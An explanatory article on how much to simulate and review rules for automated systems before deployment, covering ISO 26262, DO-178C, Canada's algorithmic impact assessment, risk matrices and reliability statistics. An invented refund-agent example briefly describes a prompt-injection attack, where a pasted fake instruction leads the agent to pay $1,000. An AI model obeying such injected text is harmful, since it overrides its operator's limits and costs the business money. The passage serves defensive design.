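# Simulation and structured review of rules for machine behaviour before deployment: how much, and how far to trust them

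## What rules govern machine behaviour, and how can they be checked before use?

Rules govern machines that act without waiting for a person at every step. A benefits program compares an applicant's age with a legal minimum, a driverless car keeps its distance from the car in front, and a software assistant stops before it deletes a file. A rule set is the collection of instructions, limits or specifications that people write to determine what a machine does in a given situation. It can be as short as a single line of code or run to many pages of ordinary prose.

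An organisation can look for faults in a rule set before use, or discover them during use, when they can harm customers or the public. Checking beforehand takes time and money, and every method misses some faults. How much to check, and how far to trust the result, depends on the kind of rule and what could go wrong with it.

### Four kinds of rule

The simplest kind of rule is a fixed limit or formula in code. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, which sets out when federal software must meet the government's requirements for automated decisions, gives the example of a system that restricts a programme to people aged 18 or over. The guide leaves such a system outside the directive where a regulation plainly requires the age limit, because the software then doesn't replace anyone's judgement. Equally simple software can fall under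 the directive if officials drew up its criteria from their own experience and discretion. A rule that is short in code can therefore still need careful review. A programmer can read an age limit in seconds and test it on applicants aged 17 and 18, but neither check shows whether 18 is the right limit.

A formal traffic rule is a legal duty that engineers have rewritten as a logical condition. *SanDRA* (2025), a paper on automated vehicles that use a language model to choose manoeuvres, takes the German rule on following distance: the gap must generally be large enough to stop safely even if the vehicle ahead brakes suddenly. A computer cannot evaluate "large enough", so the formal version requires the gap to exceed a computed safe distance. A simple way to compute one is to compare the two cars' stopping distances:

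safe distance = v·t + v²/(2a) − w²/(2b)

Here v is the speed of the following car, t its reaction time and a its braking rate, while w and b are the speed and braking rate of the car ahead. If both cars travel at 30 metres per second and brake at 8 metres per second squared, the braking terms cancel, and a reaction time of half a second gives a safe distance of 15 metres. If the following car can brake at only 6 metres per second squared, the safe distance rises to about 34 metres. The legal sentence gives no braking rates, so whoever formalises it has to supply them, which means making assumptions about tyres, load and road surface.

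Many traffic rules also concern the order of events. Engineers often write these rules in temporal logic, a notation for stating what must happen before, after or until something else. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025), a survey of such methods, gives the example that a car facing a red light must eventually stop before the intersection. With some of these logics, engineers can also measure the margin by which a car complied, which is more informative than a pass or fail.

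A written specification is looser. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) describes in prose how the company wants its language models to behave, and OpenAI trains its models towards it. The document ranks instructions by authority. Nobody can override the "root" rules, whereas a "guideline" can be overridden implicitly by context. One root rule in the October 2025 version requires a model to minimise side effects, especially irreversible ones. In the accompanying example, a user asks for a mailbox clean-up. A compliant model offers to list the newsletters before it unsubscribes from any, and to archive old promotional mail instead of deleting it; a model that starts deleting in bulk violates the rule. Because the model learns the rule through training rather than having it written in code, its behaviour can differ from the text. OpenAI acknowledges this in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026),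 which presents the specification as a target, usually set up to three months ahead of current behaviour.

The last kind of rule is a permission, which fixes what an AI agent (a language model that can operate other software) may do without asking. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* documents the permissions of Claude Code, a programming agent. In Manual mode, the agent may read files freely but must ask before doing nearly anything else. Another mode also lets it edit files and run common file commands without asking. In "auto" mode, most actions go ahead without a prompt, and a second model does much of the reviewing that the user would otherwise do. The user cannot change the mode by asking Claude in the chat, because the program around the model controls the setting. OpenAI's developer documentation describes a similar arrangement, in which the model can still select a sensitive action,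 such as cancelling an order, but the run pauses until a person approves or rejects it. Such a permission does not depend on the model's training, but the surrounding program must cover every route by which the model could take the action.

Real systems mix these kinds. *SanDRA* considers putting traffic law into the language model's written instructions but does not rely on this, because the model might interpret the wording ambiguously. A separate verification step applies the formal rules instead.

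### Three ways to fail

A machine can do harm because its rule is bad. *Control*, a chapter of *What Went Wrong?*, a casebook of industrial accidents, describes a water supply that was also used for firefighting. A low-pressure alarm was meant to warn staff when they needed an alternative supply. When someone shut off the supply by mistake, pressure stayed trapped in the pipe and the alarm did not sound. The alarm worked as specified, but it measured only pressure, and its designers had wanted to know whether water was available.

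There is some evidence that faults in specifications are common. In *Out of control* (2003), Britain's workplace-safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), analysed 34 incidents involving industrial control systems. According to a trade-press summary, FMLink's *HSE publication helps FMs keep control systems safe*, the primary cause was inadequate specification in 44% of them, design and implementation in 15%, and changes made after the system entered service in 20%. The sample is small and the analysis dates from the first edition of 1995, so the percentages are a poor guide to how often a modern AI system will fail for each reason. They are still a reason not to spend the whole budget on checking whether the machine obeys. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-testing model specs reveals character differences among language models*, also report thousands of cases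 of contradiction or ambiguity in the prose specification they examined.

A good rule does not help if the machine fails to follow it. In ordinary software, the usual cause is a programming error. Trained models can also fail for other reasons, several of which OpenAI names in its account of the *Model Spec*. Training may lag behind a revision of the Spec, or may accidentally teach behaviour that conflicts with it. A model may also give the right answers in training for unintended reasons and then behave differently when the situation changes.

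The remaining possibility is that the rule is sound and the machine follows it, but the setting differs from the one its designers assumed. The 15-metre gap calculated above is safe if both cars brake equally well, but not if an overloaded van is following a sports car. Under Canada's guide for administrative systems, a department makes a significant modification if it changes the population of clients whom an existing system affects. It must then verify compliance again, with an updated impact assessment, even if the code is unchanged.

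It is not always clear whether a rule is bad or was used in the wrong setting. The alarm rule, for example, could be considered fine for a plant in which nobody closes that valve by mistake. In practice, telling the two apart depends on whether the designers wrote down their assumptions, so that somebody can compare them with the actual plant. Without that record, the difference may only become clear in the accident report.

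### What each method of checking can detect

Simulation means running the machine, or only its rules, in an imitation of the setting where people will use it. A test on the real system runs the actual machine, with its real hardware or live software, under controlled conditions such as a closed track or a small trial. In a structured review, people examine the rules using a set method, record their findings and leave the decision to a named person. These categories partly overlap. For example, the University of York's *Using simulation*, part of its guidance on assuring robots and autonomous systems, mentions set-ups that feed simulated inputs to real physical equipment.

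Under the York guidance, a simulation should represent the real world well enough for its purpose, which determines which details matter. To check a car's sensing, engineers need a simulation that closely matches raw sensor data and models the weather, but they don't need a detailed model of how the vehicle moves. A simulation that provides good evidence on one question may therefore be nearly worthless for another.

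Even a good simulation tests only particular scenarios. According to *MakSafe* (2026), a paper on formal road-safety rules, existing scenario tools for automated vehicles are effective at generating concrete cases but do not mainly reason about general safety properties. Mathematical proof can address such properties. The survey of traffic-law methods mentions work that verified safe-distance keeping with a proof assistant, a program that checks every step of a formal argument. Such a proof covers every case in its mathematical model, including those no tester would have thought of, but it does not cover conditions the model leaves out, which might include wet roads.

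| | Simulation | Test on the real system | Structured review |
|---|---|---|---|
| **The rule is bad** | Detects it only if testers judge outcomes by some standard other than the rule itself | Same condition, though real surroundings may produce harms that nobody had listed | Well suited: reviewers can ask what the rule is for and how it could defeat its purpose |
| **The machine does not follow the rule** | Well suited, for failures that occur in the scenarios tried | Detects faults in hardware or live software that a simulation leaves out, usually in far fewer trials | Partial: reviewers can read code, but cannot infer a trained model's behaviour from its specification |
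| **The setting differs** | Detects it only where testers deliberately vary the assumption | Detects it only as far as the trial resembles later use | Can bring an unstated assumption to light, but cannot show whether it holds |

Simulation can miss a bad rule if engineers don't count the right failures. If engineers had simulated the water supply a million times and counted a run as a failure only when the pressure fell and the alarm stayed silent, the alarm would have passed every run. They would have needed to count the runs in which no water was available, and an engineer who thinks of that has already done the important part of a review.

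Because the methods miss different problems, regulators tend to ask for several. DGITM's *Use of scenarios for safety demonstration* (2023), from the French transport ministry, describes how a United Nations working group on automated vehicles combines audits, virtual testing, track tests and tests in real conditions.

### An invented example: the refund agent

In this invented example, an online retailer runs a support agent, a language model with access to the shop's order and payment systems. The agent receives 50,000 requests a month and may issue refunds of up to $200 each without an employee's approval. Assuming one refund per request, the retailer could pay out at most $10 million a month in unapproved refunds, though nobody expects every request to end in a $200 refund.

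**The rule is bad.** It limits each refund made without approval to $200 but sets no limit per order. A customer who bought a $600 appliance makes three requests for a partial refund of $200, and the agent pays all three. Each payment complies with the rule. A simulation that counts unapproved refunds above $200 finds no violations, and neither does a trial on the live payment system that uses the same measure. A reviewer who asks how a customer might get round the limit has a good chance of seeing the gap, as does a tester who adds up the refunds on each order.

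**The machine does not follow the rule.** A customer pastes in a fake instruction from the retailer to pay $1,000. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* illustrates its safeguards with a similar attack. If the $200 limit is written only in the agent's instructions, the agent may pay. If the payment software rejects larger sums without an employee's approval, the $1,000 cannot go out, although the agent might still send $150 to someone not entitled to a refund. An error in one request out of 1,000 would mean 50 wrong decisions a month. Simulation suits this problem well because testers can send the agent thousands of hostile messages without losing money. They would still need to test the real system to learn whether the payment block is switched on.

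**The setting differs.** The retailer set the $200 limit on the assumption that nearly all damage claims are honest, and its testers modelled their simulated customers on last year's conversations. Then a post on a popular forum explains that the agent refunds small sums without asking for a photograph. False claims rise from 1 in 100 requests to 5 in 100, or from 500 a month to 2,500. If each one succeeded at the full $200, the monthly loss would rise from $100,000 to $500,000, even though the agent still obeys the same limit. Replaying last year's conversations gives no warning of this, because they predate the post. Reviewers could have recorded the assumption about honesty and asked what rate of false claims would make $200 too generous, and testers could then have simulated that rate. The actual rate only becomes known once customers use the agent.

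### Why not check everything equally?

Risk combines how severe a harm would be with how likely it is, and many schemes also count how hard it would be to undo. A risk tier is a category, assigned to a system or rule set, that sets the minimum checking it must receive. Checking is proportionate when riskier rules are checked more thoroughly, so a rule whose failure would be grave or irreversible gets more checking than one whose failure would be a nuisance.

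Suppose the refund agent also has a rule about greeting customers by their first name, and the retailer checks both rules the same way, by having an employee read 50 sample conversations for each. That is more than the greeting rule needs and far too few for the refund rule. If the agent mishandles one refund request in 1,000, a random sample of 50 will contain no errors about 95% of the time, even though customers encounter about 50 errors every month. Reading several thousand conversations for each rule would catch the refund errors, but it would also mean spending most of a working month checking greetings.

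Checking every rule in equal depth may also wear out the reviewers. OpenAI's *Model Spec* warns that users who must repeatedly confirm trivial actions may start confirming them all automatically, and Anthropic recommends its auto mode partly as a way to reduce "prompt fatigue". Both remarks concern approvals while an agent is running, but people reviewing hundreds of unimportant rules before deployment would probably start approving them automatically too.

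The objection to proportionate checking is that it depends on ranking the rules correctly. If someone places a dangerous rule in a low tier, it gets a shallow check, which is unlikely to reveal the mistake. Published advice leaves it unclear which tier the $200 refund belongs in. AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, suggests in its documentation that an agent's read-only actions proceed freely, that one reviewer approve low-risk changes, and that financial transactions face stricter approval. By that standard, the agent should not pay anyone unsupervised. OpenAI's guide to building agents proposes rating each of an agent's tools as low, medium or high risk, based on factors such as reversibility and financial impact, and lists "authorizing large refunds" among the actions that need human oversight until confidence in the agent grows. It leaves the retailer to decide whether $200 is large.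 A single $200 payment probably is not, but the agent can make thousands of them a month, and rating actions one at a time will miss this.

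## How is risk turned into a required depth of checking?

Carmakers, aircraft manufacturers and Canadian government departments follow published schemes for deciding how much checking is required, rather than leaving each developer to decide which failures count as serious. An analyst enters certain facts about a possible failure, obtains a tier and looks up the checking that tier requires. The EU's AI Act and the safety policies of AI companies also use tiers, but the schemes for cars and aircraft are older and specify in much more detail how the tier affects testing.

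### Cars: ISO 26262

ISO 26262, first published in 2011 and revised in 2018, is the international standard on harm from malfunctioning electronics and software in road vehicles. Engineers list the ways in which a function could fail, and pair each failure with the driving situations in which it would matter. A car that steers by itself is a different hazard in a car park than on a motorway. They then rate each pair on three scales:

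| Rating | Severity (S) | Exposure (E): how often the car is in the situation | Controllability (C): who could still avoid the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | Light or moderate injuries | Very rarely | At least 99% of drivers |
| **2** | Severe injuries, survival probable | Less than 1% of operating time | At least 90% of drivers |
| **3** | Fatal injuries, or survival uncertain | 1% to 10% of operating time | Fewer than 90% of drivers |
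| **4** | (not used) | More than 10% of operating time | (not used) |

Each scale also has a zero, for example for a fault that injures nobody, and a hazard with a zero on any scale needs no safety level. For other hazards, engineers read the level from a table in the standard. Adding the three numbers gives the same result, with 10 meaning level D, 9 meaning C, 8 meaning B and 7 meaning A. For a lower total, the company's ordinary quality management is enough. Of the 36 combinations without a zero, 18 need only ordinary quality management and one reaches D.

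Suppose the motor in a car's power steering could turn the wheels without a command. At motorway speed this could kill (S3), many cars spend more than a tenth of their operating time at such speeds (E4), and few drivers could react before leaving the lane (C3). These ratings total 10, so the level is D. If the manufacturer fits a motor weak enough for at least 99% of drivers to hold the wheel against it, controllability improves to C1, the total falls to 8, and the level drops to B.

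The manufacturer could not get the same reduction by adding a software limiter to the steering system. Under ISO 26262, engineers rate the hazard as if the system's own safety mechanisms were absent. Otherwise, the limiter would justify lighter checking of the system that contains it.

The higher the level, the stricter the methods and the more independent the people doing the checking must be. At level A, the standard highly recommends an informal walk-through of the software, and from level B a formal inspection. A team may replace a highly recommended method with another, but must justify the choice. At level C, someone from outside the team must assess whether the function is safe. At level D, this assessor must also be independent of the responsible department in management, resources and authority to release the product. The level D target for dangerous random hardware failures is less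 than one in 100 million hours of operation, ten times stricter than at C.

Exposure measures how often the car is somewhere a failure would be dangerous, not how often the part fails. Controllability depends on somebody being able to react. In a car without a driver, only other road users can, so the same fault may move from C1 to C3, which raises the level by two steps.

### Airborne software: DO-178C

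DO-178C, which the American standards body RTCA published in 2011, covers software on board aircraft. It assigns software a level based only on the worst effect the software could cause or contribute to. Engineers determine that effect in a safety assessment of the whole aircraft system, and the software team must then meet the objectives for the resulting level.

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | Of these, with independence | Code that the tests must cover |
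|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | Catastrophic: normally the loss of the aircraft, with multiple deaths | 71 | 30 | Every condition within every decision |
| **B** | Hazardous: serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 69 | 18 | Every decision |
| **C** | Major: much smaller safety margins, possible injuries | 62 | 5 | Every statement |
| **D** | Minor: slightly more work for the crew | 26 | 2 | No requirement |
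| **E** | No effect on safety | 0 | 0 | No requirement |

An objective is something the team must show, for instance that the source code complies with its requirements. Independence means that someone other than the author does the verification, sometimes with the help of a tool. The number of objectives increases most from level D to level C. Level A has only two more objectives than level B, but it requires independent verification for 12 more.

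The last column concerns structural coverage, which measures how much of the code the tests have exercised. For example, a rule might control the wing panels that help slow an aircraft after landing. It extends them if the pilot has armed them and the wheels are either carrying weight or spinning.

At level C, a single test in which the panels extend would run the statement that extends them. Level B also needs a test in which the decision comes out the other way, such as a landing with the panels unarmed. At level A, testers must show that each of the three conditions can change the result on its own, and four tests are enough for this:

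| Armed | Weight on wheels | Wheels spinning | Panels extend? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| No | Yes | No | No |
| Yes | No | No | No |
| Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

The first two tests differ only in whether the panels are armed, the first and third only in weight, and the last two only in spin. Suppose a programmer wrote "and" instead of "or", so that the panels needed both weight and spin. A team at level B could test one landing where everything is true and one where the panels are unarmed, and both tests would pass despite the error. The first test in the table would expose it. The method also stays practical as rules grow, since a rule with ten conditions needs at least 11 tests, compared with 1,024 for every combination. ISO 26262 uses similar measures for cars and highly recommends this one, the strictest, only at its level D.

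All four tests would pass even if the rule itself were bad. In 1993 an Airbus A320 landed on a wet runway in Warsaw, touching down first on one set of main wheels. For about nine seconds it met neither the weight condition nor the wheel-speed condition in its software, and the panels stayed in. The aircraft ran off the end of the runway and two people died.

The DO-178C level does not depend on how likely a failure is. This avoids an argument over numbers that nobody can measure before the first flight, but a failure that could happen on every flight gets the same level as an equally severe one that needs a rare combination of events. The extra work for level A is meant to leave fewer mistakes in the software, though meeting the objectives does not justify claiming a particular failure rate.

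### Public decisions: Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment

Canadian federal departments must score software that makes or supports an administrative decision about a client, such as whether someone receives a benefit. The government launched the requirement in 2019 and last amended it on 24 June 2025, according to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Progress on AI in government*.

The current version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, dated May 2026, has 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation. Answers to the risk questions can earn up to 169 points: 55 for data, 52 for impact, 22 for the project, 17 for the system, 15 for the algorithm and 8 for the type of decision. Answers to the mitigation questions, which cover topics such as consultation, data quality and privacy, can earn up to 77.

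The Secretariat's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025) gives the wording of the questions. A department rates reversibility by picking one of four answers, from "reversible" to "irreversible", and rates duration from brief to perpetual. It also rates the possible effect on people's economic interests, from "little to no impact" to "very high impact", and has to explain that rating in writing. No risk question requires an expected error rate. The question about scale is about the proportion of clients the system will be applied to, so the answer could be the same for a programme with 500 clients and one with five million.

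The level follows in three steps:

1. Add up the points for risk to get the raw score.
2. If the mitigation score is at least 80% of its maximum, which means 62 of the 77 points, deduct 15% from the raw score. Otherwise, deduct nothing.
3. Divide the result by 169. Up to 25% is level I, 26% to 50% is level II, 51% to 75% is level III, and anything higher is level IV.

A project with a raw score of 95 scores 56%, which is level III. If it earns 62 points for mitigation, its score drops to 80.75, or 48%, which is level II. With 61 points it gets no reduction and stays at level III. Canada therefore gives credit for safeguards that ISO 26262 would leave out of the rating. The credit covers only safeguards that the department reports in the questionnaire. Measures that the directive then requires because of the level do not lower it. Only a new assessment with updated facts can change the level.

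Those measures are in Appendix C of the directive. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) contains the version proposed for the 2025 amendment. In the table below, the peer-review row follows the Secretariat's current *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*, and the other rows follow the November 2024 proposal.

| | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
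|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Peer review** | None | At least one expert | At least one expert | At least two experts and two independent reports |
| **Human role** | The system may decide alone; staff can override it | As level I | A person makes the final decision | As level III |
| **Explanation** | General account of how the system works | Also individual reasons for a refusal or regulatory action | As level II | As level II |
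| **Training** | Basic, by role | As level I | Recurring, and includes technical aspects | As level III |
| **Approval** | Assistant deputy minister | Assistant deputy minister | Deputy head of the department | Treasury Board |

From level II up, the department must also analyse how the system might affect different population groups, and the review or a plain-language summary must be public before the system goes into use. The proposal closed a gap in the earlier text of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, which let a department publish the system's specifications in a peer-reviewed journal instead of consulting a reviewer. The earlier text also required no specific approval at levels I and II.

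The Canadian levels determine who examines a system, who approves it and how much it may decide alone, but they provide much less guidance on how many cases to try. The Secretariat lists the testing and monitoring of outcomes among the baseline duties, which are the same at every level. A department with a level IV system has to find more reviewers, but the scheme has no equivalent of the coverage column in DO-178C.

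### The refund agent on a grid

Many organisations use something simpler, a risk matrix: a grid with severity on one side, likelihood on the other, and a tier in each cell. The retailer with the refund agent might draw this one:

| Loss in a month | Less than 1% likely | 1% to 10% likely | More than 10% likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Under $10,000** | Light | Light | Medium |
| **$10,000 to $1 million** | Light | Medium | Deep |
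| **Over $1 million** | Medium | Deep | Deep |

Light checking could mean a colleague reads the rule and 50 sample conversations. Medium checking could add several thousand simulated requests and a reviewer from another team. Deep checking could add hostile testing, a small trial with real customers and a named executive's signature.

At an error rate of one in 1,000, the agent would make about 50 mistakes a month. These would cost about $10,000 if each were for the full $200, but many refunds are smaller, so the actual loss would be lower. A small loss that occurs nearly every month belongs in the top right cell, so the refund rule starts at Medium.

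Several facts would raise the tier. The retailer already receives about 500 false claims a month, and if the agent pays more than 50 of them at the full $200, the loss passes $10,000 and the tier becomes Deep. A surge to 2,500 claims, like the one after the forum post, would make that much more likely. If the payment software does not enforce the $200 limit, the loss has no fixed ceiling and could reach the grid's bottom row. Paying refunds as gift cards, which customers can spend at once, would make mistakes harder to reverse. The grid also counts only the retailer's losses, so it leaves out customers whom the agent wrongly refuses. If some of them depend on their refunds, the retailer needs a second severity scale.

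### Can a grid rank risks wrongly?

One failure on the retailer's grid would cost $900,000 and has a 0.9% chance of happening in a given month, so its expected loss (the loss multiplied by its probability) is $8,100. Another would cost $12,000 and has a 12% chance, so its expected loss is $1,440. The grid puts the first in Light and the second in Deep, although the first has more than five times the expected loss.

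In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox found mathematically that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, for example less than 10%. Many different risks share a cell, and some smaller risks are rated higher than larger ones. He concluded that where severe failures tend to be rare and mild ones frequent, a matrix can be "worse than useless", leading to worse decisions than choosing at random.

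A grid with only four cells shows how that can happen. Let loss and probability both run from 0 to 1, and split each in the middle. A hazard with a loss of 0.35 and a probability of 0.4 rates low because it is in the lower half on both scales, and its expected loss is 0.14. A hazard with a loss of 0.65 and a probability of 0.1 rates medium because its loss is in the upper half, but its expected loss is only 0.065. If loss and probability always add up to 0.75, as in these two cases, every hazard rated low has a higher expected loss than every hazard rated medium, so anyone who fixed the medium ones first would always be fixing the smaller risks first. This pattern is plausible because organisations usually get rid of failures that are both severe and frequent.

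Careful design removes some of these errors. Cox proposed that every risk in a matrix's top category should exceed every risk in its bottom category. The retailer could meet this condition by ending its middle band at $100,000 instead of $1 million. The expected loss would then be at most $1,000 for a failure rated Light and at least $1,000 for one rated Deep, though Medium would still overlap with both.

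A firm may reasonably fear one ruinous loss more than many small ones, so expected loss may be the wrong measure. But that makes the grid look worse, because the failure rated Light was the one that would cost $900,000. Where a team has usable numbers, it should probably compare them directly and keep the grid for cases where it has none.

This criticism applies to some published schemes more than others. It mostly doesn't apply to DO-178C, which leaves out likelihood. In ISO 26262, each step in exposure or controllability is roughly a factor of ten, so adding the ratings works much like multiplying the probabilities. Severity has no such scale, and the standard does not establish that a death is ten times as bad as a severe injury.

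Canada's score has a different weakness, because it adds up things that have no common unit. The questions on data can contribute more to the total than the questions about what happens to people. A system that scored the maximum for impact and for type of decision, and nothing elsewhere, would have 60 of 169 points, or 36%. That puts it at level II, where it could make its decisions without a person. A real system would score further points, such as for using personal information, but it would need another 27 to reach level III.

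### Who sets the score?

In Canada, the department that wants the system completes the questionnaire. It has an interest in a low score, since level III means staff must make every final decision, which may defeat the purpose of automating. It can lower the score without lying by choosing "moderate" over "high" on several questions, and each choice may be defensible.

There is little evidence on how departments have filled in the forms. Kaye (2024), in *How Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment Process and Algorithm Has Evolved*, interviewed two officials who oversee the tool and an immigration lawyer who follows its use. Departments had published 22 assessments by then, nearly half of them from the immigration department. One official acknowledged that quality varied. IT departments had often run the early assessments, and he suggested that technical staff without a background in law or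 social impacts might be ill-equipped to do so. Both officials thought assessments improved when departments brought in people from several disciplines. These are the impressions of people who run the scheme, and Kaye did not rescore any assessments, so her work does not show how often a system was assigned too low a level.

The obvious remedy is outside review of the score, which Canada requires from level II upward. The reviewer first checks the answers against the available evidence and confirms the level. Under the Secretariat's guide, if any answers need correcting, the reviewer should not proceed until the department has addressed them. The department selects the reviewer and may pay for the work, which the guide lists among the possible conflicts of interest that the department must assess.

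A department that underrates its system enough to place it in level I needs no peer reviewer, so the most serious underrating is the least likely to be noticed. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for a system used in recalculating claims gives a raw score of 30, a mitigation score of 29 and a rating of level I, so no peer review was required. An earlier version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* had a maximum of 126 points for risk. If the department used that version, its score was 24%, and three more points would have made peer review mandatory. Nothing suggests that the department scored anything wrongly, but no outside expert had to check its scoring.

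ISO 26262 handles this better. It requires an independent review of the original hazard analysis, whatever level the analysis produces, and the reviewer must be as independent as the assessor at level D. Canada could copy this at modest cost by having an outsider check the answers for every level I system, or for a random sample of them, without fully reviewing the software.

Publication also helps, because departments must post their final assessments online. The lawyer Kaye interviewed learned from one unusually detailed release that travel history and country of origin, among other things, affected how an immigration tool sorted applicants. As part of the 2025 revision, the Secretariat's *Overview 4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making* proposed that the responsible assistant deputy minister sign a report confirming compliance before a system goes into use. Having to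 sign would give a senior official a reason to ask how the team arrived at its score, though it would not correct a wrong one.

### Scoring before the evidence exists

A team needs the tier early to plan its testing, but it learns much of what determines the tier only through testing. Boeing's 737 MAX is a well-known case of an early estimate that went wrong. Its MCAS software could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. The US National Transportation Safety Board reported in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process and the Effects of Multiple Alerts and Indications on Pilot Performance* (2019) that Boeing had rated an unwanted activation in normal flight as "major", two steps below catastrophic. Boeing assumed that pilots would recognise and counteract the problem.

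Boeing's simulator tests for the 737 MAX reproduced the unwanted stabiliser movement but not the faulty sensor that could cause it, so the test pilots did not face the additional alarms that such a fault sets off. The hazard rating relied on an assumption about how pilots would respond, and the tests left out the conditions that made this assumption false. One aircraft crashed in 2018 and another in 2019 after this kind of sensor failure, killing 346 people.

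Canada handles the problem of timing by requiring two assessments, one at the start of the design phase and another just before the system goes into use. Departments must also update the assessment on a schedule and after significant changes. Reassessment catches a bad early guess only if someone has learned something new since the previous assessment.

Under the Canadian instructions, a department that does not know the answer to a question should select the option with the lowest score, which is risky. If the team behind the project with a raw score of 95 cannot answer questions worth 12 of those points, the score falls to 83, or 49%, and the project moves from level III to level II because the team knows less about its own system. Some questions in the 2025 wording offer "unsure" or "unknown" as an answer and require an explanation, which at least gives a reviewer something to follow up.

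ISO 26262 does the opposite. Engineers are to choose the higher rating when there is reasonable doubt. This gives the team a reason to investigate, whereas under the Canadian instruction an investigation can only raise the score or leave it unchanged. But teams know little at the start of a project, so many systems would begin in a high tier, and tired reviewers could end up checking all of them with equally little care.

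The burden is smaller if the first tier is provisional and quick tests can lower it. The retailer does not know what share of false claims its agent will pay, so it would start the refund rule at Deep. It could then send the agent 500 simulated false claims, which would take an afternoon. If the agent pays 200 of them, the rule stays at Deep. If it pays five, the retailer has some grounds for moving the rule down to Medium, provided that the simulated fraudsters are about as inventive as real ones.

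## How many trials show that failures are rare?

Five hundred simulated false claims could be enough to decide the refund agent's tier because the retailer only needed to know whether the agent pays more than one false claim in ten. If it paid five of the 500, the true share could plausibly be as high as 2%, still far below one in ten. If the retailer would tolerate an error only once in 10,000 requests, it would need many more trials to show that the error is that rare. For failures that kill people, the number of trials needed can be more than anyone could run.

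### What a clean run shows

Suppose the agent issues a wrong refund with the same probability p on every request, and that the result of one request has no bearing on the next. It handles a single request correctly with probability 1 − p, and n requests in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. A tester who has seen n clean trials can ask how large p could be before such a run became surprising. If "surprising" means a chance below 5%, the limit is where

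(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n·ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

If n trials produce no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. To bound wrong refunds at 1 in 10,000, the retailer therefore needs about 30,000 trials without a wrong refund. At 50,000 real requests a month, a failure rate at that bound would still mean about five wrong refunds a month.

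The 95% means that an agent with an error rate above 1 in 10,000 would get through 30,000 trials without an error at most 5% of the time. It does not mean that the agent has a 95% chance of being good enough. A tester needs about 3/p trials for 95% confidence, 4.6/p for 99% and 0.7/p for 50%.

A single error raises the total required to about 47,000 trials. The retailer should choose its plan beforehand, because adding trials after an error weakens the test. If it runs 30,000 trials and adds another 17,000 whenever it sees exactly one error, an agent that errs once in 10,000 requests will pass nearly 8% of the time instead of 5%. If the retailer repairs the agent after the error, it has to start counting again. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) likewise states that reliability claims in general need tests on the same version of the software.

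A failure that occurs once in 10 million requests has about a 9.5% chance of appearing in a million trials (1 − (1 − 1/10,000,000)^1,000,000). The testers would probably see nothing, and could then claim only that the rate is below 3 in a million, 30 times the true rate. The retailer might not see this failure for 17 years, but a service that handles 10 million requests a day would see it about once a day. OpenAI, whose models handle very large numbers of messages, gives a detection limit of about 1 in 200,000 messages for one of its pre-release methods.

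### Road deaths and flight software

In *Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation report, Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied the clean-run formula to driverless cars. The United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars have no higher a death rate, a developer would need to drive them about 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

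That is the best case because it assumes that nobody dies. If the cars' true death rate were 20% below the human one, the developer would need about 11 billion miles for an 80% chance of demonstrating the difference, which would take the same fleet roughly 500 years. For a 5% difference, it would need 215 billion miles. A fleet of 2,000 cars could drive 275 million miles in about eight months, but would still need 26 years to drive 11 billion. The human death rate might also change in the meantime, as it has fallen from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994.

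Injuries are much easier to test for because they are more common. Kalra and Paddock calculated that, at the human rate of 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, 3.9 million miles without a reported injury would be enough. Their fleet could drive that far in two months. A company can therefore have useful statistics on injuries before release but almost none on deaths.

Aircraft software has to meet an even stricter standard. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) considered a requirement of no more than one failure in a billion flights of ten hours each. Software that just meets this requirement fails on average once in 10 billion hours, so observing a single failure would take about 1.1 million years with one test unit and 114 years with 10,000.

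Butler and Finelli, both at NASA, also examined two shortcuts. The first is to repair faults as testers find them and extrapolate from the improvement. In an earlier experiment, a program's chance of failing on a given input fell from 98% after the first repair to below 0.1% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would reach the required reliability after 23 repairs, but finding the 23rd fault alone would take about 340,000 years at ten inputs a second.

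The other shortcut is to have separate teams write three versions of the program and use the majority output. If each version fails on one input in a million, and they fail independently, two will fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion. But programmers can make the same mistakes. In an experiment that Butler and Finelli describe, researchers ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found far more shared failures than independence would predict. Testing directly for independence runs into the original problem, because shared failures can be too rare to observe. If two versions failed together once in 10 million hours, a hundred years of testing would probably show no shared failure.

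Their argument is strongest for software that must respond many times a second. By their figures, if each test took a tenth of a second, testers could demonstrate the same reliability in 1.3 years for a system that receives one input a day. The refund agent is more like this slower system than a flight computer, because the retailer can run many copies at once and no physical process sets the pace. Butler and Finelli caution that testers must also judge whether each output is correct, which often takes longer than producing it.

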